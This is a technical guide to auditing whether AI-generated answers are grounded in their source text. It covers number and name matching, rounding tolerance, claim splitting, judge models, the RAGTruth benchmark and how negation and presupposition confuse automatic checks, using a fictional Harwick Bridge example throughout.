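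Exact conversions should count as matches. *Return of EM* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) collects examples of correct answers that string matching rejects, including a film length of "2 hours and 18 minutes" where the reference answer was 138 minutes. Converting a currency, however, requires an exchange rate for a particular date, so an answer that converts the cost of the Harwick Bridge to dollars is ungrounded unless the corpus also contains that rate.

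A percentage matches its equivalent fraction, so 98% matches 0.98, but it does not match the count used to calculate it. One agent that Nguyen and Bagci studied reported "48 points" when the data showed 48 episodes out of 200, which is 24 percentage points. Because 48 appeared in the data, a search that ignored units could have accepted the wrong figure.

A checker needs a separate list of number words, such as "six", "thirteen", "a dozen" and "half". Many checkers skip small numbers because they occur everywhere. Nguyen and Bagci ignore whole numbers below 10, and Gupta permits 0 to 3 for the same reason. In the Harwick answer, a checker would miss the invented "six arches" if it exempted numbers below 10 or had no entry for "six". It is better to extract a small number together with the noun it counts and search for the pair. The passage doesn't contain "six arches", so the checker would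 correctly flag the phrase.

### How much rounding to allow

The digits in the answer show how precise it claims to be. Let *a* be the number in the answer, *s* the number in the source, and *u* the place value of the last digit that the answer states. The two match if

|*s* − *a*| ≤ *u*/2.

Nguyen and Bagci use this rule for decimals. An agent had printed 15.1 where the data gave 15.04. The last digit of 15.1 is in tenths, so the rule permits a gap of 0.05. The actual gap is 0.06, which is too large. A person skimming the paper would probably have missed the error.

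Whole numbers that end in zeros are harder, because £410,000 could be exact or rounded. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a system that displays a number as verified only after a program has matched it to a database. The system allows a tolerance only when the text contains a qualifier such as "about". The same condition works here. If there is a qualifier, *u* is the place value of the last nonzero digit; otherwise, the zeros count as stated digits.

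| Answer | Source | Place value *u* | Permitted gap | Actual gap | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.41 million | £412,000 | £10,000 | £5,000 | £2,000 | Yes |
| about £410,000 | £412,000 | £10,000 | £5,000 | £2,000 | Yes |
| £410,000 | £412,000 | £1 | 50p | £2,000 | No |
| £0.42 million | £412,000 | £10,000 | £5,000 | £8,000 | No |
| £412,350 | about £412,000 | £1 | 50p | £350 | No |

The answer in the last row is more precise than its source, but a common grading shortcut would accept it. *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (2026) instructs its grader to treat 1.98 as consistent with a standard answer of 2, because it rounds to 2. This may be reasonable for marking a calculation, but in a grounding audit it would accept digits that can't have come from the source.

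Solatorio's rule for rounding has a related weakness. It rounds both numbers to a precision fixed in advance before comparing them. In his example, the World Bank gives the Philippines' economic growth as 5.7%, and a policy of rounding to whole numbers accepts 6%. Taken literally, it would also accept 5.9% and 6.4%, because both round to 6. Rounding to the precision used in the answer would reject them.

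A fixed percentage is another common choice. Tamang and colleagues accept answers within 0.5% of the reference value, which works for telling one large sum from another. For the Harwick Bridge, this tolerance would accept a cost of £414,000 and any opening year from 1922 to 1940. Years, dates and identifiers should have no numerical tolerance.

### Values computed from the source

No rounding rule can match the £262,000 to the passage, because the passage contains no number near it. Tamang and colleagues had the same problem with a question about the difference between Gujarat's fiscal deficit and its revenue surplus. The answer, Rs. 30,021.95 crore, follows from two figures 47 lines apart but appears nowhere in the report. One of their measures counts an answer as grounded only if every figure in it occurs in the text the system read. They also made sure that the results of their nine arithmetic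 questions did not occur in the document, so a correct answer to any of these fails the measure. Gupta's instructions had the same effect, because they told the human judges to count a sum of permitted numbers as absent from the evidence.

Instead of looking a number up, an auditor can repeat the calculation that produced it. Nguyen and Bagci compared the two methods on 300 numbers that AI agents had added to or changed in research papers. Two models, working separately, used the raw data to audit the numbers and agreed that 13 were wrong and 193 were right. For the recalculation, the model that had written each paper supplied a few lines of code for each number. The code had to read the raw data and could not contain the printed value or round the result.

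| Method | Errors caught, of 13 | Correct numbers flagged, of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking the value up | 1 | 22 |
| Recalculating it | 12 | 24 |

People checked 122 of the numbers by hand and found 16 errors. Recalculation had caught 14 of them, and looking the numbers up had caught three. But recalculation does not reduce the false alarms. In eight of its 24 false alarms, the code calculated the wrong quantity, and in seven it read a written note instead of the data.

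The agents in that experiment worked with large files of results and constantly computed new figures. An ordinary question-answering system mostly copies figures, so a search will find more than one in 13 of them. The method is still useful for the numbers that a search misses. For each number marked "not found", the auditor asks a model for the operands and the formula. A program then confirms that every operand appears in the reference text and does the arithmetic. For the Harwick answer, the record would read "£412,000 − £150,000 = £262,000, both in sentence 2", and the number would no longer be flagged. The matcher should label such numbers "computed" and keep them separate from direct matches, because a reviewer still has to judge whether the formula fits the sentence.

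A result can't be more precise than the numbers used to calculate it. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering calculations, recomputes each step from the operands shown in the answer and checks that the result is correctly rounded, without requiring more precision than those operands can determine. If the Harwick passage gave the cost only as "about £410,000", an answer could say that others paid about £260,000, but it would have no basis for saying £262,000.

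If the program tried every combination of numbers in the source instead of using the model, many wrong numbers would match a result by accident. A source with 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a sum, a difference and two ratios, which makes 19,800 possible values. If the auditor uses this shortcut, it should cover only numbers with the same unit in the same sentence or table.

### Names

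The usual tool for matching names is an alias list, which holds the acceptable forms of each name. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can identify people from anonymised text, strips titles from names and then builds the list automatically. It uses a dictionary of nicknames, such as Bob and Rob for Robert, and rules for initials and name order.

Lee and colleagues had a language model write variants of each reference answer, including its dates and numbers, and then used plain string matching. The matcher's agreement with human graders rose from 86.8% to 92.8% on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and from 84.1% to 87.9% on Natural Questions, a set of search queries. A language model that graded every answer directly did slightly better, at 95.3% and 88.1%. But a reviewer can read a list of variants and remove a bad entry before it affects any results.

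An answer may shorten a name from the passage but not add to it. "A. Lorne" and "Lorne" are acceptable forms of "Ada Lorne", but "Ada Margaret Lorne" is not, because "Margaret" isn't in the passage.

Short forms become ambiguous when two people share a surname. Suppose a larger Harwick corpus also mentioned Arthur Lorne, a builder. "A. Lorne" would then fit both people, so the program should record both and send the item to a reviewer. If the answer says "Mr Lorne", the "Mr" indicates Arthur, which is a reason to store titles in a separate field instead of discarding them. Company names can also look like people's names, and *Who Gets Named* had to filter out such firms.

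Transliteration, the rewriting of a name in another alphabet, causes the most failures. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested how well a name-matching program finds people on public sanctions lists, with 200 names in each group. The program found every exact name and every listed alias. When names were given in Turkish spelling, it found 90.5% of those originally written in Cyrillic but only 69.0% of those originally written in Arabic. A second search channel raised these figures to 96.0% and 74.0%.

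People rarely spell their names in the Latin alphabet the way conversion rules do, so converting every name by rule doesn't solve the problem. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) applied five automatic schemes to names in Indian scripts. Depending on the scheme, only 0.8% to 4.5% of the results matched the recorded Latin spelling exactly, and on average about a third of the characters differed. An alias list therefore has to contain spellings that people use, taken from documents or registers.

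### Why near matches are unreliable

Fuzzy matching accepts two strings if they are similar enough, which makes it attractive for scanned text and variant spellings. *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026) gives the formula for one widely used score:

score = 100 × 2*M* / (length of one string + length of the other),

where *M* is the number of matching characters. The formula treats all characters alike, so one changed digit costs no more than one changed letter in a long word. Applied to the Harwick passage, it gives these scores:

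| In the passage | In an answer | Same meaning? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 1931 | 8 May 1931 | No | 90 |
| 3 May 1931 | May 3rd, 1931 | Yes | 70 |
| £412,000 | £417,000 | No | 88 |
| £412,000 | £0.412 million | Yes | 36 |
| Ada Lorne | Ida Lorne | No | 89 |
| Ada Lorne | A. Lorne | Yes | 82 |

Every wrong item scores higher than every right one, so no threshold accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. Longer strings make this worse. Comparing the whole sentence "The Harwick Bridge opened on 3 May 1931." with the same sentence giving 8 May produces a score of 97.5.

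Approximate matching can miss wrong numbers at published thresholds. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) tolerates about one wrong character in five, to allow for scanning errors. This would distinguish 1931 from 1937, because one character in four has changed, but would treat £412,000 and £417,000 as the same. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) checks that quoted passages occur in a document and accepts a similarity above 0.85. One wrong digit in a 300-character quotation lowers that score by about 0.003. Both thresholds may suit their original purpose of recognising text despite small differences, but in a grounding audit a small difference may be the error.

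Comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that many search systems use to represent a text's meaning, is no safer. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could pick out the text with the right number. Their average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and accuracy was at chance level for four-digit whole numbers, the form years take. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that numbers with similar digits often get more similar embeddings than numbers with similar values.

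Fuzzy matching is still useful for suggesting candidates among names. *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (2026), a study of Arabic manuscripts, used it to find writers who appeared under two spellings. "Botros Hassan" scored 98% against "Boutros Hassan" and 97% against "Botros Hasan". The researchers reviewed every suggested pair by hand, looking at context and handwriting. In an audit, fuzzy matching can likewise suggest that "Ada Lorn" is Ada Lorne, but a person must decide. Digits have to match exactly after conversion. If a scan has damaged the digits in the source, the reviewer should look at the page image.

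### Matches by chance

The more numbers the reference text contains, the more likely a wrong number is to match one of them. The Gujarat report contains 58,791 numbers but only 15,960 different ones, so a value typically appears in several places, most of which concern something else. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that finding a quotation in the source does not establish that it supports the claim.

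Nguyen and Bagci measured the effect by changing every decimal number in a set of papers and rerunning their lookup. The lookup was already stricter than a plain search because it accepted a stored value only if that value's labels shared a word with the surrounding text.

| Evidence searched | Values per paper | Real numbers matched | Altered numbers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables in 20 papers | 28 to 1,528 | 85.9% | 76.1% |
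| Files of 10 research projects | 3,217 to 579,052 | 94.8% | 91.2% |

In the project files, altered numbers matched nearly as often as real ones, so a match was almost no evidence that a number was correct. This is another reason to search the retrieved context before the whole corpus. An auditor can run the same test on any reference text by altering the numbers in a batch of answers and measuring what share still match. That share estimates how often the matcher will accept a wrong number.

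## Checking that the source supports the whole claim

A check that only matches figures accepts the claim "The county paid £412,000 for the Harwick Bridge" because £412,000 occurs in the passage, but the passage gives it as the total cost, not the amount the county paid. This is a role error, in which the answer attaches a figure from the source to the wrong thing.

Role errors are easy to overlook. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a source text in which an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew. An AI answer changed this to "100 passengers and 5 crew", and the first annotators missed the mistake. Searching the source for each number would not reveal it, because both numbers appear there. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives another example. A web page recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says that the best pictures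 come between weeks 24 and 30. The answer offered weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures".

Even a full record of where a number came from does not rule out a role error. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a data-analysis agent that can attach a statement only to a value its code has produced. They acknowledge that the agent could still describe the value misleadingly. A reviewer can use the record to find which description to inspect, but still has to notice the problem.

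To catch these errors, a checker has to compare the whole statement with the source. It splits the answer into claims, finds evidence for each one, judges whether the evidence supports that claim, and returns the passage it used to decide.

### Splitting an answer without changing it

Most current checkers follow a method from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*. They asked AI systems to write biographies of 183 people. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and other annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia. The score of an answer is

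score = supported facts / all facts.

ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

Splitting a claim too finely can also cause a correct answer to be flagged. A careless splitter might turn "The Harwick Bridge was closed to lorries from 1962" into "The bridge was closed" and "The closure began in 1962". The passage mentions only lorries, so it doesn't support the first claim.

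The splitter in RT4CHART is a language model that splits the answer into claims, one sentence at a time. It has to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", and each claim has to make sense on its own. The splitter isn't given the source text, so the source can't influence how it words a claim. Negations remain a weak point of splitting, which matters most for denials.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) preserves a claim's conditions by attaching them to a core statement as labelled qualifiers. For example, the statement "France has a population of 64.5 million" has two qualifiers, the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments. The judge reads the core statement and its qualifiers together, but marks which part is wrong.

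They also tested how often splitters change the meaning of a text. Using 200 GPT-4 answers on varied subjects, they had two language models judge whether each extracted claim followed from the text it came from. About 98% of TriQua's claims did, compared with 96% to 97% for VeriScore, which writes claims as full sentences, and 91% to 93% for RefChecker, which reduces them to a subject, a relation and an object. VeriScore sometimes added context that wasn't in the answer. An auditor should therefore check a sample of claims against the answer before checking any against the source, to avoid blaming the system for the splitter's mistakes.

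Checking a long statement without splitting it can also lead to errors. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model tended to accept a multi-part statement on partial evidence when it treated the statement as one unit. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a compromise, in which the judge checks each small fact and then checks it again with the whole original claim in view. If an answer said "The bridge was closed to lorries", the judge would first check "The bridge was closed", then check it again with "to lorries" in view.

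### Finding the evidence and reaching a verdict

RT4CHART searches the retrieved context for evidence twice, because a judge can miss details when it reads a long text all at once and connections between passages when it reads the text in pieces.

In the local pass, a program divides the context into windows of 25 sentences, each sharing 10 sentences with the next. The judge compares the claim with each window and labels it supported, contradicted or not found. If any window contradicts the claim, the claim's provisional label is "contradicted". Otherwise, the label is "supported" if at least one window supports the claim.

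In the global pass, the judge checks the claim against the entire context. If the local pass found something, the judge gets that window as a hint but must extract the evidence again from the full text. This pass can overturn an apparent contradiction that the surrounding text explains, and it can combine evidence from several places. In an example from the paper, an answer says that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. One sentence of the source limits the extension to the free trial, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives its length. The example uses windows of only two sentences, so no window contains all three and the local pass finds no support. The global pass then corrects the verdict.

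Here is what a checker should return for three claims about the Harwick Bridge:

| Claim | Verdict | Passage returned |
|---|---|---|
| The county paid £150,000. | Supported | "It cost £412,000, of which the county paid £150,000." |
| The county paid £412,000. | Contradicted | "It cost £412,000, of which the county paid £150,000." |
| The bridge has six arches. | Not found | None |

"Contradicted" and "not found" are worth keeping apart because a reviewer can confirm a contradiction by reading one sentence, but has to search the text again to confirm that something is missing.

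The returned passage is often imprecise. For contradictions that RT4CHART had correctly detected, Yu and colleagues compared its evidence with the passages that people had marked. Only 51% of the returned text was in the marked passages, and it included 59% of the marked text. A reviewer should therefore see the surrounding sentences too. A program should also confirm that the quoted text exists, for example by using sentence identifiers, as VeriTrail does.

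### How claim size changes the score

Suppose the Harwick system writes:

> The Harwick Bridge, whose engineer was Ada Lorne, opened on 3 May 1931, cost £412,000 and was closed to lorries from 1926.

Apart from the bridge's name, the sentence has four payload items, and only 1926 is wrong. Its score depends on how the auditor counts:

| Unit of counting | Units | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
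| The sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| One claim per item | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Core statements and qualifiers | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The last row follows TriQua's method, which counts "closed to lorries" and "from 1926" separately and accepts the first. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial checker that treats each sentence as a single claim. In its example about the film *Titanic*, the checker gives no supporting citation for "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", although Winslet did star in the film.

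Trivial claims can also raise an answer's score. If the splitter extracted "The Harwick Bridge is a bridge" from the sentence above, the score would rise from 75% to 80% with no change in the answer. Min and colleagues' formula gives every fact equal weight, which they state as an assumption.

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of counting claims, using 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already scored. When they counted cores and qualifiers separately, the automatic scores differed from the human ones by about 8 percentage points on average. When they counted each core with its qualifiers as one claim, the difference was 9 to 10 points. The comparison somewhat favours counting them separately, because the human scores came from *FACTSCORE*'s atomic facts, which are also small units.

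Splitting a claim into smaller ones does not always improve the verdict. On a set of mostly difficult single claims that came with their evidence, Liu and colleagues had the same model check each claim whole or in parts. They compared F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Checking claims whole was slightly better with one model (86.2 against 85.9 for TriQua, which checks them in parts) and clearly better with another (87.6 against 83.5). Splitting made the checker stricter, because one rejected part was enough to reject the claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites research in which the best claim size depended on the checker.

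An auditor should choose the unit before seeing any results and use the same splitter for every system under comparison. Reporting the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim also helps, since that figure doesn't depend on how many pieces the splitter produces. The Harwick answer counts toward this share because it contains an unsupported claim.

### RAGTruth, the usual test set

Many teams test their checkers on RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 AI answers in which people marked every ungrounded passage they found. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to six models. The inputs cover three tasks:

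- answering everyday questions from three web passages
- describing a business from a structured record, with fields such as parking and opening hours, and up to three customer reviews
- summarizing a news article

Two annotators marked each answer independently, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. They agreed on whether there was an error for 91.8% of answers, but on only 78.8% of the exact passages.

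RAGTruth's annotators sorted errors by whether they conflicted with the source or had no basis in it, and by whether they were evident or subtle. Errors with no basis in the source were much more common than conflicts. RAGTruth counts true statements as errors if the source doesn't support them, so its standard is close to that of a grounding audit. It marks these statements separately for anyone who wants to exclude them.

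Annotators found at least one error in 68.6% of the business descriptions, 29.1% of the answers to questions, and about 30% of the summaries. One cause of the errors in the business descriptions was that some models treated empty fields in the business records as "no".

The six models are now old: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their June 2023 versions, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. There were errors in 14% of GPT-4's answers and 66% of Mistral's. A checker that catches Mistral's mistakes may do worse on a current system, whose errors are likely to be rarer and harder to see.

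### Three kinds of checker

**Trained entailment models.** A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. Developers can train a fairly small model on labelled examples to judge this. Vectara sells a checker that scores how consistent an answer is with its source. LettuceDetect, a related open-source model, marks the words in an answer that look unsupported. Trained checkers suit large volumes of answers because they need no long prompts or written reasoning.

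An auditor can give a general-purpose language model the claim, the evidence and instructions in ordinary language, and have it judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The model needs no special training, and the auditor can change the rules by editing the prompt.

**Alteration tests.** The checker changes a claim and looks at whether the judge's verdict changes as it should.

Yu and colleagues tested examples of all three on two versions of RAGTruth, which were relabelled because the original annotators had missed many errors. RAGTruth++ has 408 answers, and RAGTruth-Enhance, which Yu and colleagues produced, has 2,675.

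| Checker | Precision, ++ | Recall, ++ | Precision, Enhance | Recall, Enhance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara (trained) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.894 | 0.608 |
| LettuceDetect (trained) | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| RT4CHART (judge) | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.781 | 0.920 |
| MetaQA, adapted (alteration) | 0.941 | 0.216 | 0.853 | 0.102 |

The trained checkers raised few false alarms but missed many bad answers. Each result depends on one threshold, so a stricter setting might have caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

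RT4CHART's lead looks smaller when the system is compared with a simpler judge. GPT-4o mini, the model that runs inside RT4CHART, reached an F1 of 0.727 on RAGTruth++ (precision 0.861, recall 0.630) from a single prompt, without splitting or separate passes. The full system reached 0.776. RT4CHART gained more in locating the error, where it raised F1 from 0.081 to 0.404. Its global pass helped less consistently than its design suggests. It raised recall from 0.655 to 0.718 on RAGTruth++ but left F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance unchanged.

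RT4CHART's results also depend on which model is the judge. With GLM-4.7 instead of GPT-4o mini, it caught 99.2% of the bad answers in RAGTruth-Enhance, but a third of its flags were wrong. Yu and colleagues also found that it can miss changes in certainty, such as when an answer states as fact something the source only suggests.

### Altering the claim or the evidence

*MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam) describes an alteration test for retrieval systems. It splits the answer into claims and has a model write reworded versions and opposites of each one. A judge then decides whether the context supports each version. If the original claim is sound, the judge should accept the reworded versions and reject the opposites. Each wrong verdict gets a penalty of 1, and each "not sure" gets 0.5. A claim's score is its average penalty, and the answer's score is the highest of its claims' scores.

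| Claim | Reworded version supported? | Opposite supported? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The county paid £150,000. | Yes (0) | No (0) | 0 |
| The county paid £412,000. | No (1) | Yes (1) | 1 |
| The bridge has six arches. | Not sure (0.5) | Not sure (0.5) | 0.5 |

The method catches the role error if the judge reads the passage correctly. The claim about the arches scores exactly 0.5, the team's threshold, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that score leads to a flag. This matters because claims that the source never mentions were the most common errors in RAGTruth. An auditor should set the threshold slightly below 0.5.

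In the team's test on a company's internal documents, the most reliable settings reached an average F1 of 0.94 over five runs. That figure is probably optimistic, because the test set had only 67 answers, 31 of them bad, and the team used the same answers to choose those settings from 26 candidates. The paper compares MetaRAG only with other versions of itself, so it doesn't show whether checking four to ten altered versions of each claim works better than asking the judge once. MetaQA, an earlier alteration method, had very low recall in Yu and colleagues' test, although they had to adapt it to check answers against a fixed context.

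Another way to test a match is to alter the evidence. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* removes the strongest piece of evidence, or strips out punctuation, capitals and symbols, and measures how far the support for a name or number falls. A large fall suggests an accidental match. This can expose a match that depends on formatting, but not the county's £412,000, because that figure stays in the passage after every cosmetic change.

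### Matching against judges on 2,700 answers

In July 2026, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues directly compared matching with language-model judges in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. They work at FlowX.AI, a company whose checking software combines the two. For the comparison, they wrote a simplified public version of the software's matching component. This version extracts claims from an answer, looks for them in the source by exact and fuzzy matching, checks the arithmetic, and calculates a grounding score.

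They used RAGTruth's original labels and counted an answer as bad if it had at least one marked error. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on 15,090 training answers, then applied it unchanged to the 2,700 test answers, 900 from each task.

| Answers | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if every answer got a flag | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,700 | 0.415 | 0.842 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.640 |
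| Business records | 0.654 | 0.952 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.667 |
| Summaries | 0.266 | 0.475 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.575 |
| Questions | 0.207 | 0.912 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.569 |

The column for flagging every answer is not in the paper, but follows from its figures. Răduță and colleagues call matching a strong detector for structured records, citing its F1 of 0.776. The published figures imply that about 64% of those answers were bad and that matching flagged about 94% of all the answers, good and bad. A program that flagged every answer would have done equally well on F1. AUROC is more informative here because it doesn't reward a checker for flagging almost everything. Matching's AUROC of 0.667 on the business descriptions is better than chance, but not by enough to call it strong. On free text, matching was only slightly better than chance.

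The fuzzy matching and arithmetic added little. A version that accepted only exact string matches had an AUROC of 0.627 overall. In a simulation, withholding the half of the answers with the lowest grounding scores raised the share of good answers from 65.1% to 76.0% with the full matcher, and to 75.0% with exact matching.

The team then had two small commercial models judge the same answers, and averaged each judge's score with the matching score:

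| Method | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | 0.640 | 0.416 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.846 | 0.681 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged with matching | 0.841 | 0.692 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.843 | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.4-mini averaged with matching | 0.837 | 0.705 |

Both judges did far better than matching and about as well as each other, although they come from different companies. Averaging either judge's score with the matching score lowered AUROC slightly. Răduță and colleagues explain that a plain average gives the weaker method as much weight as the stronger one.

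Average precision gives a slightly different result. It averages precision measured at successive points down the list, starting from the most suspicious answer, so it gives more weight to the top, where a reviewer would start. Adding the matching score raised average precision by 0.011 for both judges. The gain is small and the paper gives no margin of error, but matching may add something.

Răduță and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each method from labelled answers, or flagging an answer if either method flags it, but they tested neither option. The second would need a much stricter matching threshold than the one in the experiment, at which matching alone flagged about 71% of the answers. The paper also doesn't report the judges' results separately for each task, so it doesn't show how far the judges' advantage holds on structured records.

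### Where matching still helps

Matching is most useful when the source has labelled fields. If a bridge database stores the total cost and the county's share separately, a program can compare the answer's figure for the county's payment with the correct field and reject £412,000 without a judge.

FlowX.AI's software approximates this for documents such as invoices by looking for a value near an expected label. In an illustrative scoring scheme, finding the exact value adds 0.30 to the score, finding it beside its label adds 0.40, and a valid format and a plausible size add 0.15 each. A real figure in the wrong place would lose the 0.40 and score 0.60. The RAGTruth experiment did not include this label check, so its results are not evidence for or against it.

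The label check is unreliable in ordinary prose. In "It cost £412,000, of which the county paid £150,000", the words "the county paid" come just after £412,000, so a program that looks for nearby words could accept the false claim that the county paid £412,000.

Matching is also cheap enough to run on every answer, because a text search costs very little. By comparison, Yu and colleagues spent $27.93 to check 2,675 answers with GPT-4o mini, or about one cent each. At that price, a million answers would cost about $10,400. An auditor with a limited budget can run matching on everything, then send a judge the answers it flags and a random sample of those it passes. The sample is essential because matching missed more than half of the bad summaries in RAGTruth.

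Matching and judging fail for different reasons. A judge may accept a wrong figure that looks plausible, just as the answering model did, or miss two swapped digits. A text search compares characters, so it finds no match for €1,243.56 if the invoice has €1,234.56. Claims on which the two methods disagree are therefore a good place for a reviewer to start. If the judge accepts a claim whose number has no match, the number may be a calculation or a paraphrase, or the judge may have misread it. If the number matches but the judge rejects the claim, a role error is likely.

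How closely the two methods agree depends on the kind of answer. Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *PANINI-DR*, scored AI research systems both ways. They counted the correct answers that a program could find in each system's saved evidence. Separately, they had a judge remove every unsupported claim, then graded what was left. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the task is to identify something from detailed clues, their own system, PANINI-DR, scored 70.7% by matching and 72.0% with the judge, and a rival, SLEUTH, scored 54.0% and 55.3%. The gaps were wider on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several sources. PANINI-DR scored 66.1% by matching and 73.2% with the judge, and SLEUTH scored 55.2% and 67.1%. One likely reason is that some FRAMES answers are calculated, such as a person's age on a given date, and appear in no source. For a system that mostly looks up names, matching may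 be good enough to track changes from week to week, but a system that combines facts needs a judge.

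## Why denials confuse automatic checks

"The Harwick Bridge was not closed in 1950" is a good answer to the question about the 1950 closure, but a text search, a claim splitter and a judge can each mark it as an error because a denial has to repeat the statement it rejects.

### Mentioning without asserting

To assert a statement is to put it forward as true. A writer can also mention a statement without asserting it. Each of these sentences mentions a closure in 1950, and none of them asserts one:

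- The bridge was not closed in 1950.
- You asked about a closure in 1950.
- If the county had closed the bridge in 1950, drivers would have needed another route.
- It is a mistake to think that the bridge was closed in 1950.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), an affirmative statement normally introduces something new into a conversation, while a negative one typically denies something a participant has already said or considered. The answer therefore repeats the user's year in order to deny it.

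Searching for the word "not" does not reliably identify denials. "The bridge stayed open throughout 1950" denies that the bridge was closed that year, but contains no negative word. "If the bridge was not closed in 1950, it was busy that year" contains "not" but leaves open whether the bridge was closed.

### What "not" applies to

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. "It was not closed in 1950 for repairs" rejects a combination of three things:

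not (closed **and** in 1950 **and** for repairs)

Strictly, this is true if any one of the three is false. Readers usually take the writer to mean something narrower, and the next sentence often shows what:

| Next sentence | What the writer denies | What the writer still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| "It stayed open all year." | The closure | Nothing about a closure |
| "The repairs were in 1955." | The year | A closure for repairs |
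| "The reason was a flood." | The reason | A closure in 1950 |

Only the first version is a good answer. The second invents a closure in 1955, and the third accepts the user's false premise even though it contains the word "not". A checker that reads one sentence at a time cannot tell them apart.

Scope can also be ambiguous when a sentence contains "all" or "every". The encyclopedia's example is "Everybody didn't leave", which can mean that nobody left or that some people stayed. The answer "All vehicles were not banned in 1962" is ambiguous in the same way. It agrees with the Harwick passage if it means that not all vehicles were banned, because the ban covered only lorries, but contradicts the passage if it means that none were.

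### Assumptions that survive a denial

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted instead of stating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) illustrates this with "It's the knave that stole the tarts". Anyone who says this accepts that the knave did something illegal and that somebody stole the tarts. Someone who says "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" doesn't accuse the knave, but still takes the theft for granted.

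Linguists call this survival projection, and many ordinary expressions produce it. Every sentence below contains both "not" and 1950, and every one accepts the false premise:

| Sentence | Expression responsible | Assumption that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The 1950 closure was not the county's fault. | "The 1950 closure" | There was a closure in 1950. |
| Drivers did not know that the bridge was closed in 1950. | "know that" | The bridge was closed in 1950. |
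| It was not the county that closed the bridge in 1950. | "It was not … that" | Somebody closed it in 1950. |

A writer can cancel an assumption by denying it directly, as in "The 1950 closure was not the county's fault, because there was no closure that year." An auditor therefore has to read the whole passage before deciding that the writer has accepted a premise.

Philosophers disagree about how to classify such a sentence when its assumption is false. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "The king of France is not bald" has two readings. On one, France has exactly one king and he is not bald, which is false because France has no king. On the other, it is not the case that France has exactly one king and he is bald, which is true. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence presupposes that France has a king, so when there is none, the question of whether it is true does not arise.

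An auditor does not have to settle this. The auditor can write the assumption as a separate claim, "There was a closure in 1950", and check it against the source. To find the assumption, the auditor can turn the sentence into a question ("Was the 1950 closure the county's fault?") or an "if" clause and note what the speaker still takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends trying several such constructions because negation alone is sometimes misleading.

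### Where the tools go wrong

Besides wrongly flagging 1950, a text search can accept a false denial. "The bridge was not closed to lorries from 1962" contradicts the passage, but the search accepts it because 1962 has a match, and adding or removing "not" doesn't change the result.

If an answer says "The bridge was not closed in 1950" and the splitter drops the "not", the judge receives the claim "The bridge was closed in 1950". The judge correctly finds no support for this claim, and the audit counts it as an error in the answer, even though the answer denied it.

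A splitter that separates a core statement from its qualifiers can cause the same error even if it keeps every word. If it stored "not" as a qualifier, the core would read "The bridge was closed". Liu and colleagues' prompt for TriQua forbids this and requires the negation to stay inside the relation, as in "was not closed". The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* has the model list the relationships in a sentence, including any explicit negation, before splitting it. A model can still fail to follow either instruction, so the auditor should include denials in the sample of claims to compare with the original answers.

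The splitter can also take the premise from the question. It often needs the question to interpret a short answer, and after "No, that's wrong" it might write down the statement the answer rejected. Liu and colleagues instruct the model not to split the question itself, and to use the question only when the answer is a short phrase, such as a name, that cannot form a fact on its own. This exception helps catch answers that accept a false premise. If the answer to "Why was the Harwick Bridge closed in 1950?" is just "Deck repairs", the splitter can produce "The bridge was closed in 1950 for deck repairs", and the judge can then reject it.

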